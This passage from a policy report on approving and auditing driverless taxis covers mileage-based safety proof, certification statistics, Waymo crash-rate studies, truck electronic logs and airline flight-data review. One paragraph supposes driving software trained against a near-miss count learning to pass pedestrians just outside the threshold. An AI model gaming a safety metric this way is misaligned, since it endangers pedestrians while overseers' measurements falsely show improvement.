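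All four reviews began after a death, an injury or a video, not as routine audits, so they provide little evidence about whether an auditor checking ordinary logs would have found the same faults in time. All four cases are also American, and no authority had approved these driving systems under a type-approval regime like that of Regulation No. 185. It is impossible to tell from these cases whether an approval authority would have spotted Uber's discarded positions or Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre.

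Four well-known cases also can't show how often audits succeed. If an audit finds a fault and the company repairs it before anyone is hurt, there may be no lawsuit, news story or public report. If an audit misses a fault that never causes a visible accident, nobody hears about that either. If auditors examined 100 fleets with serious faults, four cases much like these could follow whether they caught the faults in 95 fleets or in only five.

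## Does advance approval or later audit make systems safer?

If approval or audit makes systems safer, crash rates should fall, but fatal crashes are so rare that testing before approval can prove very little about their rate.

### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is then about e^(−rn). An authority that wants 95 per cent confidence can ask for enough miles that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing them without a death:

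e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r, or about 3 / r.

If a fleet drives 3/r miles without a death, the zero-failure rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below r per mile.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the US research organisation RAND, applied the rule to driverless cars. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule required about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

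The required mileage rises as the fatality rate for human driving falls. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* puts it at 1.12 for the same months, which would lower the requirement to 267 million. With 1,000 taxis each driving 240 km a day, the taxi company would need more than five years to cover 294 million miles. By then it would have replaced the software many times, and versions no longer in use would have driven most of those miles.

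The rule also assumes that no one dies during the test. After one death, the fleet would need about 465 million miles to support the same claim, and after two, about 617 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, in which about 96 people would die. By their method, a fleet that really was 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles for the test to have an even chance of proving that it was safer at all.

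A lower injury rate is easier to show, because Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. But a city fleet is unlikely to drive that far without a crash that hurts someone, even if other drivers cause most of its crashes.

### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying an AI system before release with computer tests, which can run much faster than cars can drive. An authority would first decide publicly how often the system may fail and in what range of conditions. A statistical test would then determine whether the system met that limit, without access to its code. In their example, an automatic braking system may fail at most once in a billion operating hours, a figure they take from aviation, and the test must show this with 99 per cent confidence.

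The test starts with a photograph of a pedestrian that the detector classifies correctly. A program makes many altered copies, with glare, lens scratches or sensor noise, and records the detector's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer for each one. If those scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the program calculates from the curve how often the detector would choose a wrong answer. It repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

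Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the necessary number of samples in advance, but they don't give it. If each test simply passed or failed, the zero-failure rule at 99 per cent confidence would require

ln(100) / 10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion independent tests without a failure.

Their margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is much more demanding. To keep the error below t with 99 per cent confidence, it requires

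n = ln(100) / (2t²).

A certificate for one failure in a billion needs a margin no larger than one in a billion, so t is 10⁻⁹ and n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that tested a million images a second would finish the 4.6 billion tests in 77 minutes, but would need 73,000 years to finish 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any measurements between 0 and 1, however much they vary, so it doesn't require fewer tests when failures are rare. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is conservative and could make developers abandon systems that are safe enough.

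A bell curve fitted to the sample can predict failures that never occurred in it, but the prediction depends on the curve holding beyond the range of the data. A one-in-a-billion failure lies about six standard deviations from the average, while a sample of 1,000 altered images will seldom reach much beyond three. In one check that Levy and Perl cite, the method estimated a language model's robustness at 94.44 per cent when the true figure was 94.61. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is 1.7 million times the failure rate that must be measured for the braking certificate.

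Other problems would remain even with unlimited computing power. The test uses only photographs that the detector already classifies correctly. If the taxi's detector misses 40 of every 10,000 pedestrians at night, the calculation leaves out those 40. The limit is also per hour, while the test produces a probability per image. If the taxi meets 100 pedestrians an hour and is allowed one failure in a billion hours, it can miss only one pedestrian in 100 billion. The zero-failure rule then requires 460 billion tests. Levy and Perl propose weighting each kind of fault by how often it occurs, but somebody has to estimate those weights. They also admit that random sampling can overlook a narrow set of conditions in which the system fails badly.

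Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept and report no results from a real vehicle. The proposal's first stage is probably its more useful part, because it requires an authority to set a numerical limit before the maker starts testing. The EU's 2022 regulation already suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours for automated vehicles. Levy and Perl's limit is a hundred times stricter, although it counts braking failures, not all of which are fatal.

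Levy and Perl repeat a claim that no airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, aviation's main software standard. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit that claim only if "failure" is defined narrowly, because the MCAS software did what its specification required but the specification itself was dangerous.

### Why driving situations are not independent

All these calculations treat each mile or image as independent of the others, which is not true in driving. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 100 images of the same pedestrian in ten seconds, and a detector that misses the pedestrian in one image will often miss them in the next. If 4.6 billion test images came from such clips, and the images in each clip were practically identical, they would amount to only 46 million independent tests. A perfect score would then support a claim of one failure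 in 10 million, which is a hundred times weaker than if every image were independent.

Driverless taxis running the same software can also share a flaw. Human drivers make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one at the same time. If 1,000 of these taxis drive in the winter's first sleet, their drives are closer to one test of the software than to 1,000 independent tests.

An authority should therefore ask how many separate snowfalls, junctions and pedestrians the evidence contains, and give much less weight to the total mileage.

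### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driverless fleets in service now provide better evidence than test programmes could. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 95 per cent reduction implies about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58.

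The company made these calculations itself, though it publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, provides an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 incidents that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

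| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas |
| Unreported human crashes | Adds an estimate for injury crashes | Excludes Waymo crashes that people would not normally report |
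| Crashes with injuries | 82% lower rate | 81% lower rate |
| Too rare to judge | Deaths | Deaths, and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists |

The two studies agree closely on injuries overall, but their human baselines differ widely in some places. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's baseline includes an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy parts of the city. Teoh and colleagues use a wider region that includes Oakland. The rate for Waymo's own vehicles in San Francisco was 0.67, which is 90 per cent below Waymo's baseline but only 47 per cent below Teoh and colleagues' baseline. This comparison is rough because the studies count injuries slightly differently, but it suggests that the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

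Neither study can show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles, and its 271.3 million miles fall short of the 294 million that the zero-failure rule would require even if nobody had died. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied. At the human rate in their data, about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over that distance, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of causing no deaths. Their results for cyclists are just as uncertain, because Waymo's three cyclist crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from 62 per cent lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high.

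Some of the difference in injuries arises because almost half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody in it. The average human driver is also a lower standard than the "competent and careful" driver in Regulation No. 185. And none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so the figures would do little to help an authority decide whether to lift the ban on the taxi driving in snow.

There is no comparable figure for other companies because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) analysed more than 2,500 crash reports in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* and found that most of the crashes happened between 2 pm and 7 pm. Without mileage, they couldn't tell whether those hours were more dangerous or just busier. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location. A company with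 a poor record has little reason to publish it voluntarily, so Waymo's results may be better than the industry's.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". That is a fair reading, but it doesn't show that approval made them safer. Waymo needs permits in California, whereas Arizona accepts a company's own certification. By Waymo's figures, its injury crash rate was below the human rate by 71 per cent in Phoenix, 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. These figures show no sign of a benefit from permits, but one would be hard to detect, because a company that develops a single driving system for both states brings the effects of California's rules to Arizona too. Cruise also had California's permits until the state suspended them.

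### What electronic logs did for lorries

Even if advance approval proves little, recording may keep operators careful afterwards. The best test comes from American lorry drivers. To limit fatigue, federal law lets them drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, followed by at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Drivers used to keep paper logs, which are easy to falsify. From December 2017, most had to use an electronic device that records driving time automatically. From April 2018, inspectors could take drivers without one off the road, according to Safety+Health's *Study questions whether FMCSA’s ELD mandate for truckers ‘has improved safety’*.

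The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that the government expected electronic logging devices in trucks to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019) tested that forecast by comparing small haulage companies with large ones. Many large companies already used the devices, so the mandate changed little for them. If the devices prevented crashes, crashes at small companies should have fallen relative to those at large ones.

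Truck crashes didn't fall after electronic logging became mandatory, and may have risen, but compliance with the hours limits clearly improved. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36 per cent soon after the mandate and by more than half under strict enforcement. But drivers at small companies also seem to have started speeding more often. Drivers earn more by covering more miles, and those who can no longer exceed the hours limits can still drive faster.

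This result covers only the first months of the mandate, and a change in the freight market that affected small companies more than large ones could have distorted it. It is still a clear warning about recording one risk but not another. The devices measured hours, and drivers complied with the limit on hours, but the limit was meant to prevent crashes, which depend on speed as well as fatigue.

A recorder wouldn't make the taxi speed up, because driving software doesn't get tired, worry about inspectors or need money. The taxi's maker might behave more like the lorry drivers. Suppose an authority counts near misses, and defines one as coming within a second of a collision. If engineers train the software to keep that count low, it may learn to pass pedestrians with 1.05 seconds to spare. The count would then fall without making the street safer. A company that had to report every hard stop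 might also make its taxis brake more gently, even when they ought to brake hard. An authority can make this more difficult by recording several related measures and checking them against injuries, which are harder to redefine.

### Recorders that somebody reviews

Studies of monitored drivers suggest that how the data is used matters more than the recorder itself. Wouters and Bos (2000) followed seven vehicle fleets in Belgium and the Netherlands in which some vehicles carried crash or journey recorders. They estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20 per cent, though the effect varied between fleets. The drivers knew that their employer could look at the data.

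Bell and colleagues (2017) separated the effect of recording from that of review in a two-year study of 315 commercial vehicles in the United States. In one group, lights in the cab warned drivers after a harsh manoeuvre, but their risky driving didn't decline significantly more than a control group's. When supervisors also reviewed video of the incidents with drivers and coached them, the odds of risky driving fell to about half of the control group's. The study measured risky manoeuvres, so it doesn't show how many crashes the coaching prevented.

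By contrast, event data recorders can hardly make ordinary car owners drive more carefully, however useful they are to investigators. Few owners know that their car has one, and nobody looks at it until after a crash.

Airlines do the most to review ordinary operations. International standards require operators of large airliners to analyse data from routine flights, and American airlines do much the same under voluntary programmes. A computer searches the data for events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. If many crews have trouble at the same runway, the airline can change its training or ask for a different approach path before there is an accident. Airlines generally promise not to punish pilots for what they find in the data, because they also need the pilots to explain what happened.

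It is hard to measure how many airline accidents recorder-based audit has prevented, because airlines introduced it along with better cockpit warnings and training, and accidents were already too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. The main evidence for it is the particular hazards that airlines found and corrected.

Flight-data monitoring probably carries over to driverless taxis better than the other examples do. There is no driver to deter, but a fleet's logs can reveal a pattern, such as late braking at one junction, and a single update can change the behaviour of every taxi, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one. But a faulty update also reaches every taxi, and Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a first repair may not be enough, so somebody has to keep reading the logs after the fix.

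### The cost of waiting

Demanding more proof before release could lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies across many possible futures: allowing automated cars onto the road when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the short-term comparisons. Over several decades, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release did better mainly because cars on the road could improve through experience while already preventing some crashes. Waymo, which would benefit from early release, cites this model in explaining why society shouldn't wait for perfect technology.

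The model's conclusion depends on the cars being 10 per cent safer on the day of release. Kalra's earlier study shows that proving so small an improvement would take billions of miles, so no regulator can check this assumption. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has also objected to excusing avoidable deaths today on the grounds that the technology might save lives later. Early failures can also delay the technology. Teoh and colleagues observe that a single crash was enough to shut down each of the driverless programmes at Uber and Cruise.

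How sure a regulator should be before approving a driverless fleet depends on how much safer the fleet might be. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a 2025 death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering a billion miles a year would be involved in about 11 deaths. If a driverless fleet replaced them and was 20 per cent safer, delaying it by a year would mean about two more deaths. If the fleet was instead twice as dangerous as human drivers, releasing it would add about 11 deaths a year. Assuming these are the only two possibilities, the regulator should be at least 83 per cent sure that the fleet is safer before approving it. If the safer possibility were an 80 per cent reduction in deaths, which is closer to Waymo's record on injuries, 56 per cent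 would be enough.

Delaying approval does more harm when it keeps more vehicles off the road. If driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving and were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, each year of delay would lead to more than 700 avoidable deaths. That is a good argument against long reviews of a system with a strong record in thousands of vehicles, but a weak one for rushing the approval of a new system, whose first few hundred taxis could save very few lives in a year. A small first release also provides information at little risk, as Danks and London argued in proposing staged approvals.

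Good records shorten the time a dangerous fleet stays on the road. At the rate in Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would cause about eight reported injuries in 10 million miles, and a fleet twice as dangerous would cause about 15. If injuries were independent, a fleet as safe as human drivers would cause 15 or more only about once in 80 times. A fleet that drives a billion miles a year covers 10 million in less than four days, so a regulator with prompt reports of injuries and mileage could have good reason to intervene within a couple of weeks. A clear signal from deaths would take months. But if the company left half the injuries out of its reports, the dangerous fleet would look as safe as human drivers.
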